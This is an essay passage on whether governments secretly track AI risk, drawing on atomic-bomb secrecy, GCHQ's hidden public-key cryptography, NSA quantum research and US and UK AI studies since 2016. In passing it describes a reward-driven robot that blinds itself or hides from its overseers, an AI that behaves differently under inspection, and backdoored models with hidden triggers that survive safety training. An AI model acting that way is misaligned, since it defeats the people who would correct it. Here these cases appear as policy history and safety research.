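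The spying continued inside the American project. The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* describes Clarence Hiskey, a Manhattan Project scientist whom the FBI and Army intelligence identified as a Soviet source. They also watched the Soviet officer who handled him, but neither man was ever arrested, and the officer escaped to the Soviet Union. The American public learned nothing from the spying during the war, because the Soviet state had its own reasons to keep quiet. In October 1944, Vsevolod Merkulov, the commissar for state security, sent Beria a letter about foreign uranium work and marked it top secret. The archive catalogues it under the wrong first name, as Merkulov (1944), *Letter from Boris Merkulov*. A secret can therefore leak to a rival state without reaching the public, because both governments then keep it.

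Soviet leaders were also slow to act on what they knew. They took their first decisions about atomic work in May 1942, and little followed until the end of the year. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, then had to interrupt this work to help protect warships against magnetic mines. In Dyakov and Gurevich's account, the real work began only in the spring of 1943, about a year and a half after the British report reached Moscow. The programme was still small, and in a letter to Beria, Kurchatov contrasted it with the enormous growth of the work abroad.

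For that year and a half the Soviet Union was close to what an earlier section called a watching group. A few officials knew that rivals were working on an extraordinarily powerful weapon, kept that knowledge secret, and built almost nothing. Someone who looked at Soviet laboratories and budgets in early 1942 would have found no sign that the state took the bomb seriously. The officials feared a rival's weapon, though, and had no reason to think a bomb might act against its owners.

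### What the American public could have known

The Manhattan Project leaked often. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) draws on the project's official history, declassified that year. Security officers handled over 1,500 cases in which secret information reached people not supposed to have it, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. The count starts in September 1943, so leaks averaged more than one a day even if it runs to the end of 1946, when the Army handed the project to a civilian commission.

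Most of these leaks seem to have been careless talk. They stayed small because people who overheard a remark about uranium seldom knew what it meant or had any reason to repeat it. Some suspected leaks were false alarms. In 1943, several Protestant clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, the isotope that fuels one kind of atomic bomb. Investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

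People did talk about the Manhattan Project, as the "someone would have talked" argument predicts, yet the secret held. The leak model in the previous section concerns exposure. A loose remark leads to exposure only if the listener understands it and someone then believes and publishes it.

In June 1943 Byron Price, the director of the US Office of Censorship, sent a confidential note to 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station in the country. According to *Beyond "Deadline"* (New York Review of Science Fiction, 2017), the note asked them not to mention atom smashing, atomic energy, uranium and a list of other elements. The government had told Price's office about the Manhattan Project only that March, because newspapers were increasingly mentioning the new plants and towns at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington state, which were too large to ignore. The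 immediate cause of the note came in April, when the British Ministry of Information let slip that saboteurs had blown up a heavy-water plant in Norway. The *New York Times* then explained that heavy water might help to release the energy of the atom. The note worked only moderately well, and in September 1944 Manhattan Project staff sent the censors a list of 77 violations.

In August 1941 the *New York Times* reported a complaint by John J. O'Neill, president of the National Association of Science Writers, that the government was suppressing news about uranium-235 and that no scientist dared to discuss his work. Albert Leffingwell, an advertising man who wrote thrillers as Dana Chambers, put the complaint almost word for word into a novel, *The Last Secret*. A character in the book says that more than 1,600 physicists are working for a government committee, and that America and Germany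 are racing to release the energy of the atomic nucleus. A reader who believed him in 1944 would have been roughly right. But the plot also includes a German death ray and a trip to an island off Peru, and the chief press censor called the book poppycock. Readers could not tell from the book alone which parts were accurate.

### "Deadline"

Science-fiction magazines had received no clear instruction. In August 1943 John W. Campbell, the editor of *Astounding Science-Fiction*, began sending a contributor named Cleve Cartmill technical advice for a story about a super-bomb. He told Cartmill it was a fact that researchers had already separated pounds of uranium-235. That was a guess, and a wrong one, since the separation plants at Oak Ridge had yet to produce anything like that amount. The physics in his letters was mostly sound and came from open sources. Cartmill copied much of it into "Deadline",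 in which an agent of the "Seilla" goes behind the lines of the "Sixa" to destroy their atomic bomb. (Readers could presumably spell backwards.)

The story, "Deadline", ran in the March 1944 issue. On 8 March Arthur Riley, an agent of the Counter-Intelligence Corps, visited Campbell's office unannounced, and Campbell lectured him at length on the public history of atomic energy. *The Astounding Investigation* (Berger, 1984), which is based on the official file, reports that within days the Manhattan Project's security division had asked its Berkeley branch to investigate Cartmill too. Agents recorded the return addresses on Cartmill's mail and had his postman question him about the story. An engineer at Bell Labs and another science-fiction writer separately told investigators that "Deadline" contained nothing secret.

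The investigators seem to have accepted that, but an officer at Oak Ridge objected. He reasoned that even if each fact was public, it was dangerous to gather them in one place and openly discuss steps the project was taking in secret. Campbell received a stern letter. He apparently gave a more flattering account later. In The Harvard Crimson's *Science Fiction Does Not Mean Spaceship* (1956), an editor who appears to be Campbell recalls persuading the FBI that readers would notice the absence of atomic stories more than the stories themselves. Flyorov had shown that this argument was sound two years before the investigation. But according to the New York Review of Science Fiction, *Astounding* published no more stories of atomic war for the next year, so the officials apparently weren't persuaded.

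Campbell also told Cartmill that researchers were afraid a uranium explosion might set off the matter around it and blow a piece of a continent off the planet. Physicists really had worried about something similar. In 1942 some of them secretly calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, and concluded that it would not. Los Alamos issued a fuller analysis in 1946, which remained classified until the 1970s. This is probably the closest historical match for secret awareness in the strict sense, because people inside a secret programme took seriously the possibility that their own technology could run out of control, and hid the work from the public. The work needed only a few physicists and some paper, and an outsider could have detected it only by first detecting the much larger programme around it.

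### A discovery that stayed hidden for 27 years

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, and delivering it safely was often the hardest part. Public-key cryptography removes the need to share a secret key. The recipient publishes one key, which anybody can use to encrypt a message to her, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts it. In the RSA system, she multiplies two very large prime numbers, p and q, and publishes the product n = pq. Multiplying is easy, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover p and q from a large enough n, and without them an eavesdropper can't work out the second key.

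James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson secretly developed much of public-key cryptography at GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, before American academics published it. GCHQ called it "non-secret encryption". Academics know it as an American invention because Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman followed with RSA in 1977.

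A cryptography text in the library of the publisher O'Reilly lists internal GCHQ reports by James Ellis in 1970, Clifford Cocks in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson in 1974 and 1976. Ellis showed that encryption without a shared secret was possible in principle, about six years before Diffie and Hellman published. Cocks had a variant of RSA about four years before RSA's public discovery, a figure that the mathematics site The Aperiodical also gives. Williamson found the equivalent of the Diffie-Hellman method about two years before they did. *Clifford Cocks, James Ellis, and Malcolm Williamson*, a tribute by GCHQ's American counterpart, the NSA, credits Ellis rather than Cocks with the system based on factoring. The list of reports supports crediting Cocks, as does Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*.

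GCHQ said nothing when the Americans published, and disclosed its own work only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. The cryptographer Matt Blaze shared the news with a mailing list on 16 December, in Blaze (1997), *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, and called Ellis's account the most interesting paper he had seen in a while. The agency released six papers written between 1970 and 1987, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. Schneier reports that experts believed the agency's claims, and Diffie accepted that the invention was parallel. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie* confirms that Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the British work when they published.

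The published accounts don't give the total number of people who knew. Besides the three mathematicians, they included Ralph Benjamin, GCHQ's chief scientist from 1971 to 1982, and presumably their managers and some colleagues at the NSA. At least one outsider, Diffie, heard a rumour and travelled to England in 1982 to ask Ellis about it. Ellis told him very little, and the story stayed out of the newspapers for another fifteen years. If fifty people knew, the chance of exposure over 27 years would be between 0.6% and 28% under Grimes's model, so the long silence would be unsurprising.

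For the last twenty of those years, GCHQ was hiding mathematics that any student could look up. LinuxSecurity's *GCHQ's Role In Advancing Public Key Cryptography For Online Security* attributes the secrecy to a wish to conceal how closely GCHQ worked with the NSA. LinuxSecurity is a trade site, and this may be only part of the reason, but it is plausible that GCHQ was protecting that relationship more than the mathematics. So if an agency turns out to have hidden some work on AI, the secrecy alone would not show that the work was important or that it frightened the agency.

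### The NSA and quantum computers

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA by quickly factoring the product n. The first intelligence agency to build one could read much of the world's encrypted traffic, so people wondered for years whether the NSA was secretly ahead in developing the technology.

On 2 January 2014 Rich and Gellman's *NSA seeks to build quantum computer* reported, based on Edward Snowden's documents, that the agency was trying to build "a cryptologically useful quantum computer" as part of a $79.7 million research programme called Penetrating Hard Targets. The documents suggested that the NSA was no closer to success than laboratories elsewhere. In the passages of the article that Techdirt's *NSA Trying To Build A Quantum Computer To Crack Lots Of Encryption* (2014) reproduces, the agency seems to regard itself as level with laboratories sponsored by the European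 Union and the Swiss government, and to expect no immediate breakthrough.

The $79.7 million budget for Penetrating Hard Targets covered other tasks besides building a quantum computer. The published budget text, The Washington Post's *CBJB Quantum Excerpts* (2014), gives no dollar figure for the quantum work, so the total is only an upper limit on that work's budget. The sum is still often given as the price of the quantum computer. For example, PBS NewsHour's *NSA aims to build quantum computer that could crack world's encryptions* (2014) describes an investment of nearly $80 million in building one.

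According to the same text, the agency hoped to demonstrate complete control of two semiconductor qubits in the 2013 fiscal year. Breaking RSA would take thousands of reliable qubits, so an agency that already had a code-breaking machine would hardly set itself such a modest goal. An even more secret project could have existed elsewhere, and Rich and Gellman note that the full extent of the research remained unknown. But such a project would not explain why the agency was also paying for the slower one and describing it to Congress in a classified budget.

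Most of this did not surprise physicists. Physics World notes that in 2006 the NSA had openly announced a joint institute for quantum technology with the University of Maryland and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The leak revealed a classified effort in the same place whose express purpose was code-breaking. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then at MIT, said in a story carried by WRVO (2014) that the NSA would not be doing its job if it weren't following the field. He also thought it unlikely that the agency could be far ahead of open research without anybody knowing.

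Both remarks came after the leak, so they aren't successful predictions. They do suggest a sensible default assumption about AI, that an intelligence agency probably follows any technology relevant to its work but probably doesn't have a large lead in one that needs expensive equipment and scarce experts.

### What the leaked budget leaves out

The quantum excerpts came from the American intelligence budget for 2013, which totalled $52.6 billion. The Penetrating Hard Targets program accounted for about 0.15% of it. The parts of the budget that became public contain no known line on the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

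That is weak evidence that no group was watching AI risk. The newspapers that held the documents published only selections, partly at the request of officials, and the three pages of quantum computing excerpts have many marked cuts. The budget listed quantum computing research under the title Penetrating Hard Targets, and research on AI risk could sit under a title just as vague. A small group would also be hard to notice in the budget, since six analysts who cost $250,000 a year each would make up about 0.003% of the total.

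Officials drew up the 2013 request in early 2012, before image-recognition results persuaded many researchers that neural networks would work. A secret programme to build advanced AI would have been remarkable then, and its absence from the leaked pages is modest evidence that there was none. The pages can't show what any agency has done since.

### Thinking machines

American officials once worried in private about Soviet intelligent machines. Around 1960, Soviet scientists were promoting cybernetics as a way to run the whole planned economy through a network of computers. Cybernetics is the study of how machines, organisms and organisations regulate themselves by feedback, as a thermostat does. The CIA set up a special branch to study Soviet cybernetics, and its warnings reached the White House. The historian Slava Gerovitch describes these events in *InterNyet* (2008).

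In October 1962 Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, wrote a memo to the president's brother Robert about the Soviet commitment to cybernetics. He thought that by 1970 the Soviet Union might have whole industries under the control of "self-teaching computers", which would give it a tremendous advantage. He concluded that if Americans went on neglecting the field, "we are finished". Kennedy's science adviser then convened a panel of experts to look into it.

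Schlesinger's memo was a strongly worded private warning from someone close to the president, the kind of evidence that people who suspect secret awareness of AI risk would like to find. But he feared that computers would work well for the Soviet Union, and he did not argue that they might escape Soviet control. He was also wrong about the danger he described. Soviet ministries resisted a computer network that would have taken power away from them, and the country never built it. Officials with access to secret intelligence can overrate a technology, so proof that an agency privately expected superintelligence soon would not show that it knew something outsiders did not.

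Meanwhile, the idea that the machines themselves might be dangerous was public. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the war, worked at GCHQ until 1959. In his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he defined such a machine as one that can far surpass any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Turing had gone further in a 1951 talk, saying that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

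Both men had worked at the centre of British signals intelligence, so at least one secret agency could easily have learned of the worry decades before anyone founded an institute to study it. But neither man treated it as a secret, and nobody has produced a file showing that their employers took it up. Inattention would explain the lack of such a file as well as concealment would. In the early 1960s, a machine that could design its own successor was a very distant prospect, and GCHQ was busy with Soviet ciphers.

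American officials again had a rival in mind when they next gave AI a great deal of money. In 1982 Japan began a national project to build "fifth-generation" computers that could reason. The following year the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, a planned ten-year, billion-dollar programme. DARPA announced it openly and promised an autonomous vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a system for managing naval battles. It aimed to give the armed forces more capable machines before anyone else had them.

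### How large a secret can stay hidden

| Secret | People involved | Hidden from the public | Who knew or caught up earlier | How the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb | Tens of thousands, most of them ignorant of its purpose | About 3 years from the founding of the Manhattan District | Soviet intelligence, from 1941 | The government announced it after using the bomb |
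| Non-secret encryption | Three inventors and an unknown number of colleagues | 27 years | American academics, in 1976 and 1977 | GCHQ published its papers |
| NSA quantum research | Unknown | Its general interest was public by 2006, the classified part until 2014 | Open laboratories were about level | Snowden leaked the budget |

The Manhattan Project, often cited as proof that a democracy can hide an enormous programme, had help that no AI programme has today. The country was at war and editors obeyed a censor. The official history attributes the project's secrecy largely to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers. Even then, the secret lasted only about three years, journalists noticed the plants, and the main rival knew almost from the start. A hidden AI programme of that size would have no censor to protect it, and private companies now sell satellite photographs that could reveal its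 sites.

A group secretly monitoring AI risk would more closely resemble Ellis and his colleagues at GCHQ. They needed no factory, and the agency chose when to reveal their work. If a handful of British or American officials had begun studying loss of control over AI in 2016, ten years of secrecy would still be much shorter than GCHQ's.

Whether such a group could know something outsiders don't depends on what the knowledge requires. Three British mathematicians got two to six years ahead because all they needed was a good idea. The NSA had money and a laboratory, but it was only about level with the Swiss in quantum hardware. By the same reasoning, a government might be hiding a clever insight into how to control AI systems, but it is much less likely to be hiding a system far more advanced than the companies have. The British lead disappeared within a few years without any leak, because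 outsiders were working on the same problem.

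## American studies and research programmes since 2016

In 2016 two groups working for the American government considered whether AI might one day escape human control, and both published their conclusions. A committee of federal officials thought the concern should have little effect on current policy, and a panel of scientists advising the Pentagon thought it was uninformed. Federal agencies have since spent a lot of money on research they call AI safety, but most of it has gone to making machines more reliable.

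### The White House report

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates scientific work across federal agencies, set out its views on AI in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Beforehand, the White House science office had held five public workshops and collected 161 written responses.

The report gives a fair account of the worry that, after an intelligence explosion of the kind I. J. Good had described, people could no longer understand or control the machines. This could leave humans "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The officials concluded that such long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) reproduced the passage eight days later, so the people most worried about AI knew the White House's position.

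The officials argued that, in the near and medium term, the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies whether or not the fears were justified. They did not rule out the danger. They said that work on the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems would build the skills needed to handle a worse problem later, and that some research on longer-term risks would also be prudent.

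That works for policies that help in both cases. A better way to test self-driving cars might also help test something more dangerous. But other policies make sense only if the fears are justified. A government that shared those fears might limit how powerful a system anyone could train before somebody knew how to control it, or rehearse shutting one down. Protecting privacy would not be a reason to do either. The officials could leave such measures aside only if they thought there was plenty of time.

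The report's covering letter calls it very unlikely that machines will match or exceed broad human intelligence within 20 years, or before late 2036. Yet the report cites a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents thought human-level AI at least 50% likely by 2040. Few people with that view would call human-level AI by 2036 very unlikely. The officials described the survey's predictions as highly uncertain and pointed to a review of 95 forecasts made since 1950, most of which had put general AI within the next 20 years. That record is a good reason to distrust the survey, but it is also a reason to distrust a confident forecast that human-level AI will take longer.

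### Officials assigned to watch

The subcommittee that developed the report began work in May 2016. Its members came from many federal bodies, including the Pentagon, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Part of its job was to watch for important milestones in AI. The report recommended that the subcommittee brief senior officials regularly, especially about milestones, and consider telling the public "when appropriate".

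The subcommittee was nearly a watching group, except that its existence and member agencies were public. Its briefings could still have been confidential. American intelligence agencies had representatives on it, and its report discussed losing control of AI, so it is hard to argue that they had never encountered the idea by 2016. But the same report advised against letting the idea drive policy, so membership doesn't show that an agency took the risk seriously.

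The officials had also asked researchers how a government would know that general AI was approaching. Some suggested looking for a system that could transfer what it had learned to new tasks. A program trained to translate English into Spanish, for example, might then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. By 2023 ordinary chatbots could do all of this, so anyone still tracking such milestones would have seen one reached. The officials foresaw that competition might make companies more secretive and their progress harder to follow, and they asked industry to keep the government informed.

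### Cleaning robots and self-modifying software

The report's pages on safety and control are more specific about what might go wrong. They quote at length from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", whose first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at one of the workshops and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The paper describes a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it finds no mess. The robot might disable its vision so that it never sees any, or hide whenever people are around so that they can't tell it about new kinds of mess.

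A household robot that hides from its owners is a minor example of loss of control, because it obstructs the people who would correct it. The officials saw the problem mainly as one of immature engineering, and thought AI developers could learn from people who build aircraft, power plants and bridges. Those fields have much to teach about testing, but a bridge does not detect an inspection and change its behaviour, as an AI system might.

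NITRD's *Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, which came out alongside the report, goes further. (NITRD is the programme through which the federal government manages its unclassified AI research.) Its drafters warned that the goals people program into a system may differ from the goals they intended. They also considered software that makes substantial changes to itself, and asked for research on four safeguards:

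- designs that check whether the system still follows its designers' original goals
- ways of confining a system while people evaluate it
- methods by which a system could infer what its users value
- values that the system provably could not alter by modifying itself

This is research on loss of control in the full sense, and a public federal plan called for it in 2016. The request is only one paragraph long and specifies no amount of funding. The White House report estimated the government's total unclassified spending on AI research in 2015 at about $1.1 billion.

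### What Obama told his security staff

President Obama discussed the subject with *Wired* magazine that autumn. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that Nick Bostrom directed, reprinted two exchanges from the interview. Asked about the fears of Bostrom and Elon Musk, Obama said his directive to his national security team was "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world". He wanted them to worry about hostile states and other groups using AI to break into computer systems, a problem he thought was not very different from their existing cybersecurity work.

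Obama's example was an algorithm whose only job was to penetrate the nuclear codes and work out how to launch missiles. This is misuse, since somebody has to give the algorithm that job. Joi Ito, then at MIT, added that general AI would need a dozen or two breakthroughs, which people could watch for. Obama laughed and said that somebody should stay close to the power cord, ready to pull it out.

He was joking, but the joke leaves out the worry that a system might copy itself elsewhere before anyone could turn it off. The interview is still unusually direct evidence, because a sitting president had heard of the risk, thought it was too early to worry about, and told an interviewer what priority he gave it. The simplest explanation is that he meant what he said, since his answer matches the published report, though he might have said the same to protect a secret programme.

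### The Pentagon's question

JASON is a group of scientists, mostly academics, who have advised the American government since 1960, often on secret matters. In 2016 the Pentagon's research and engineering office asked the group about general AI. JASON responded with *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which the Pentagon cleared for public release.

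The office said in its request that existing robots did reasonably well in narrow, orderly settings but badly in the open and uncertain ones that matter to the military. It concluded that "we must develop the science base" for AGI. So in 2016 part of the Pentagon openly wanted research towards AGI, because it wanted more capable machines.

Three of the Pentagon office's four formal questions were about how far the science had come. The other concerned an open letter on AI that Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and many others had signed in January 2015. More than six years before ChatGPT, the office was asking whether anyone could trust AI agents to perform correctly, and whether enough security and control could be built in to ensure that they "do what we want them to do".

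The scientists heard from 17 people over three days. One came from the Air Force Research Laboratory to talk about its own work on AGI. Another was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook, who was already among the best-known academics warning about loss of control. The group therefore had a good opportunity to hear about that concern from him.

It was not persuaded. To most computer scientists, JASON wrote, the claimed existential threats "seem at best uninformed". The argument went roughly like this:

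1. The predictions of catastrophe concern AGI, meaning machines with general abilities that can sustain long-term goals of their own.
2. AGI is a small research area that gets far more public attention than its size or success deserves.
3. The recent successes of AI come from deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. They have advanced one subject at a time and may affect AGI only modestly.
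4. So the AI revolution under way gives no sign of a revolution in AGI.

The scientists thought the word "autonomy" added to the confusion. A drone can be called autonomous if it follows complicated rules without a pilot, but they held that this was not even a small step towards a machine that chooses its own goals. They advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI modest and to put more into AI that helps people do their jobs.

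The argument depends on its third step, a forecast about technology. The scientists thought that nobody was close to building a machine with general abilities and goals of its own, and that deep learning would do little to change that. They gave no reason to think such a machine would be easy to control. The frontier models of 2026 are deep neural networks, and a single model can write software, translate and prove theorems. This removes most of the support for dismissing the fears on these grounds, though it doesn't show that the fears were right.

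The study itself contained reasons to doubt its dismissal. It noted that people had long thought the game of Go required something like general intelligence, until a deep-learning system mastered it, and that each success shifted the boundary between AI and AGI. The study supported its dismissal by quoting a panel of prominent AI researchers who had found no cause for concern that AI was an "imminent" threat. The panel looked ahead only to 2030, so someone could accept its finding and still worry about 2040.

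Their technical assessment was much less reassuring than their remarks about existential threats. They found deep learning weak on what they called the "ilities", such as reliability, accountability and verifiability, and said the networks could fail in ways for which engineers had very little intuition. The Pentagon had asked about the open letter and whether it could control these machines. They answered that methods for verifying AI agents were "at present, immature", and that the Pentagon could help AI become a true engineering discipline.

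One part of the government evidently took the same open letter for alarmism and another took it for sensible advice. JASON introduced it as a warning of dire consequences, alongside Hawking's remark about the end of the human race. The federal research plan quoted approvingly from the letter's research agenda.

### What a considered rejection shows

These studies show that American officials had heard that AI might escape control. Russell and Amodei, among others, had told them so, and the officials had recorded the warning accurately, but they did not believe it called for much action. An institution in that position counts as inattentive in the sense used here, but it already knows about the problem, so a campaigner would have to change its forecast rather than just inform it.

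The studies are also some evidence against concealment, at least by the offices that commissioned them. An office that ran a secret AGI programme would have little reason to ask outside scientists whether the necessary breakthroughs had happened. But JASON received only unclassified briefings for this study and heard nothing about weapons or other systems under development, so its report could have been the same even if a different office had been hiding a programme.

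The published study told the Pentagon that its machines would be hard to verify and that it should spend little on AGI. This would be strange advice to put in a cover story, though it doesn't rule out that the study was one.

### A study for the head of IARPA

Greg Allen and Taniel Chan were more worried in a third study, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, which they wrote as Harvard graduate students for the director of IARPA, the American intelligence community's research agency. The Washington Times (2017) presented it as a story about coming weapons, such as robot assassins and swarms of small exploding drones. The newspaper also quoted Allen and Chan as saying it was speculative but plausible that general AI, and especially superintelligence, posed "a potentially existential threat to humanity".

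Within a few months, one group of advisers told the Pentagon that this fear was uninformed, and another told the head of an intelligence agency that it was plausible. Neither study set government policy. Students wrote the second one, and it does not show what the intelligence community believed.

Jason Matheny, who directed IARPA from 2015 to 2018, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and in 2007 published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. He also helped lead the work on the 2016 research plan, which may be why it has a paragraph on value alignment. At least one senior intelligence official therefore took catastrophic risks seriously, and his concern was public, since he had expressed it in print years before he got the job. His career shows that someone with such views could rise high in American intelligence while official interest in these risks remained mild.

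Matheny later sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. In its final report of March 2021, the commission warned mainly that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in an age of AI, above all against China. It wanted non-military spending on AI research to reach $32 billion a year by 2026.

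The commission did consider some problems of control. It recommended that the United States affirm that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same promise from Russia and China. It also devoted a chapter to giving soldiers and officials justified confidence in AI systems. But it opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons and gave AGI only passing attention. The commission was extremely aware of AI's power and fairly aware of its unreliability, but its report gives little evidence that it feared an advanced system might resist its owners.

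### What the money paid for

Research budgets are a better guide to priorities than reports, provided one looks at the problem each grant was meant to solve. "AI safety" can mean preventing a system from making mistakes, protecting it from tampering by an enemy, or keeping control of a system whose own goals have gone wrong. Nearly all the well-known federal programmes addressed mistakes and tampering.

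DARPA announced in 2018 that it would spend more than $2 billion on AI over several years. Its Assured Autonomy programme, which began in 2017, dealt with machines that learn and then act in the physical world. In one project, a neural network used camera images to estimate how far a taxiing aircraft had strayed from the centre of a runway. Researchers added monitors that detected when the estimate was unreliable and switched to a simpler, safer controller. This is a problem of ordinary reliability, because the network's estimate may be wrong but the network isn't trying to defeat the monitor.

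Another DARPA programme, GARD, began in 2019 and funded defences against deliberate attempts to deceive AI systems. For example, an attacker can sometimes make a vision system mistake a stop sign for something else by putting a few stickers on the sign. This is security research, because the danger comes from a human enemy.

IARPA's TrojAI, also from 2019, came closer to addressing loss of control, probably by accident. It looked for "Trojans", hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training. A model with a Trojan works normally until it meets a particular trigger, such as a certain pattern in a photograph. People who fear loss of control worry that a model could behave well in tests and badly once it has an opportunity, without anyone having planted the behaviour. Researchers at Anthropic connected the two problems in 2024, when they trained language models with hidden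 triggers and found that standard safety training often failed to remove them. A reliable Trojan detector might therefore help with both. But TrojAI's founders had a human saboteur in mind, and someone who saw only the programme's title in a leaked budget could easily mistake it for research on loss of control.

The National Science Foundation's 2023 Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme arguably came closest to covering loss of control. It offered about $20 million over two rounds of grants, part of which came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had funded work on AI risk for years. Among other things, the programme invited proposals for inspecting the internal workings of trained models to find unexpected behaviour that ordinary tests would miss. But many of the grants went to the safety of robots, vehicles and similar machines. Spread over two years, the money comes to less than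 1% a year of what the government was already spending on unclassified AI research in 2016.

The government was willing to work on the problem in public, but a private donor already convinced of the risk had to help pay for the programme.

### A safety institute changes its name

In November 2023 the Biden administration announced an AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for 2024. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whom Muehlhauser had quoted in 2013, became the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their new models before release.

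Christiano's appointment is good evidence of open awareness, because he had spent years on alignment and nobody could have hired him to run safety work without knowing his view of the danger. However, the budget was tiny for a body meant to examine products on which companies were spending billions.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, mostly from misuse, and to look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign AI systems. CAISI continued to test frontier models.

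A month later the same administration published an AI Action Plan that asked DARPA, together with CAISI and the National Science Foundation, to develop better methods of interpreting and controlling AI systems. The plan acknowledged that developers often can't explain why a frontier model produces a particular output, and that this makes such systems hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. Research on control would therefore help a military that wanted to use more AI, much as it would have helped the Pentagon office that wrote to JASON nine years earlier. It could still reduce the risk of losing control, whatever the motive for funding it.

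In December 2025 Congress also passed a public law ordering the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of advanced AI, including AGI. None of these open programmes can show what agencies do under secret instructions, such as those in the classified annex to President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI.

### A law about catastrophes

In December 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act required the Department of Homeland Security to assess dangers that could set back civilisation worldwide or cause human extinction over the next 30 years. It lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and sudden changes in climate, along with accidental or intentional threats from emerging technologies. Because it includes accidental threats, officials could not satisfy the law by looking only at terrorists and hostile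 states.

RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the government and was by then led by Matheny, carried out the assessment and published it in October 2024. Its researchers reviewed the scientific literature on six hazards, including AI, which represented emerging technologies. For each, they considered how likely a catastrophe was, how bad it might be, how the risk was changing and how good the evidence was.

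The Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment, which federal law required, judged that the risk from AI was growing but was much harder to estimate than the risk from asteroids, which astronomers can count and whose orbits they can calculate. It treated AI largely as something that could worsen other dangers, for instance by helping someone design a pathogen or by destabilising a nuclear standoff. It also considered the possibility that people would lose power to AI systems, but gave no firm probability that a budget official could use.

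The act also required the government to plan for keeping the population alive after a catastrophe, with food, water, shelter and basic services. Such a plan would be valuable after a pandemic or a volcanic winter, but would help much less against an AI system that nobody could stop.

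## Britain from its 2021 AI strategy to a state safety institute

In September 2021 the UK government published its *National AI Strategy*, a ten-year plan to make the country a "global AI superpower". Most of it concerns skills, investment and growth, but near the end ministers stated that they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". A non-aligned system is one whose goals differ from the ones people intended.

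Officials conceded elsewhere in the strategy that AGI might seem like science fiction, but said worry about it was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". They linked to a 2016 article co-written by Stuart Russell, one of the academics who briefed JASON. They also distinguished the risk of people misusing AI from the risk of "unsafe future versions of the technology itself".

The White House had described the same danger in 2016 and concluded that it should have little effect on policy. The British government, by contrast, promised to set up "horizon scanning functions" within six months to improve its awareness of AI safety, and later to work with defence and national security officials and leading researchers on preventing catastrophic risks. The pages containing these promises list no funding for them.

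### Who put the idea there

The strategy doesn't name its drafters, so any account of who shaped it is partly guesswork. Dominic Cummings is an obvious candidate, because he was Prime Minister Boris Johnson's chief adviser from July 2019 to November 2020 and had blogged about AGI safety a few months before he took the job. In January 2020 he advertised for unusual people to work with him in Downing Street, and opened the advertisement with a quotation from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI. *Opportunity to work in Downing Street and influence UK*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, shared the advertisement and suggested that Cummings would probably be receptive to ideas about AI safety. But he left government ten months before the strategy came out, so he may have made the subject respectable without contributing to the text.

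Johnson's own speeches are weaker evidence than people sometimes suppose. In *PM speech to the UN General Assembly*, Johnson (2019) wondered whether AI would mean helpful robots or "pink eyed terminators sent back from the future to cull the human race". *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), treats this as a return to the most extreme risks. That seems to read too much into the line, which is next to one about limbless chickens in a speech mostly about surveillance and who controls personal data.

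Two years later, on the day the strategy appeared, Johnson quoted Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies existential risk, to the same assembly. In *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*, Johnson (2021) was talking about climate change and mentioned AI only as a way to grow more food. People have nonetheless cited the quotation as a sign that he was worried about AI.

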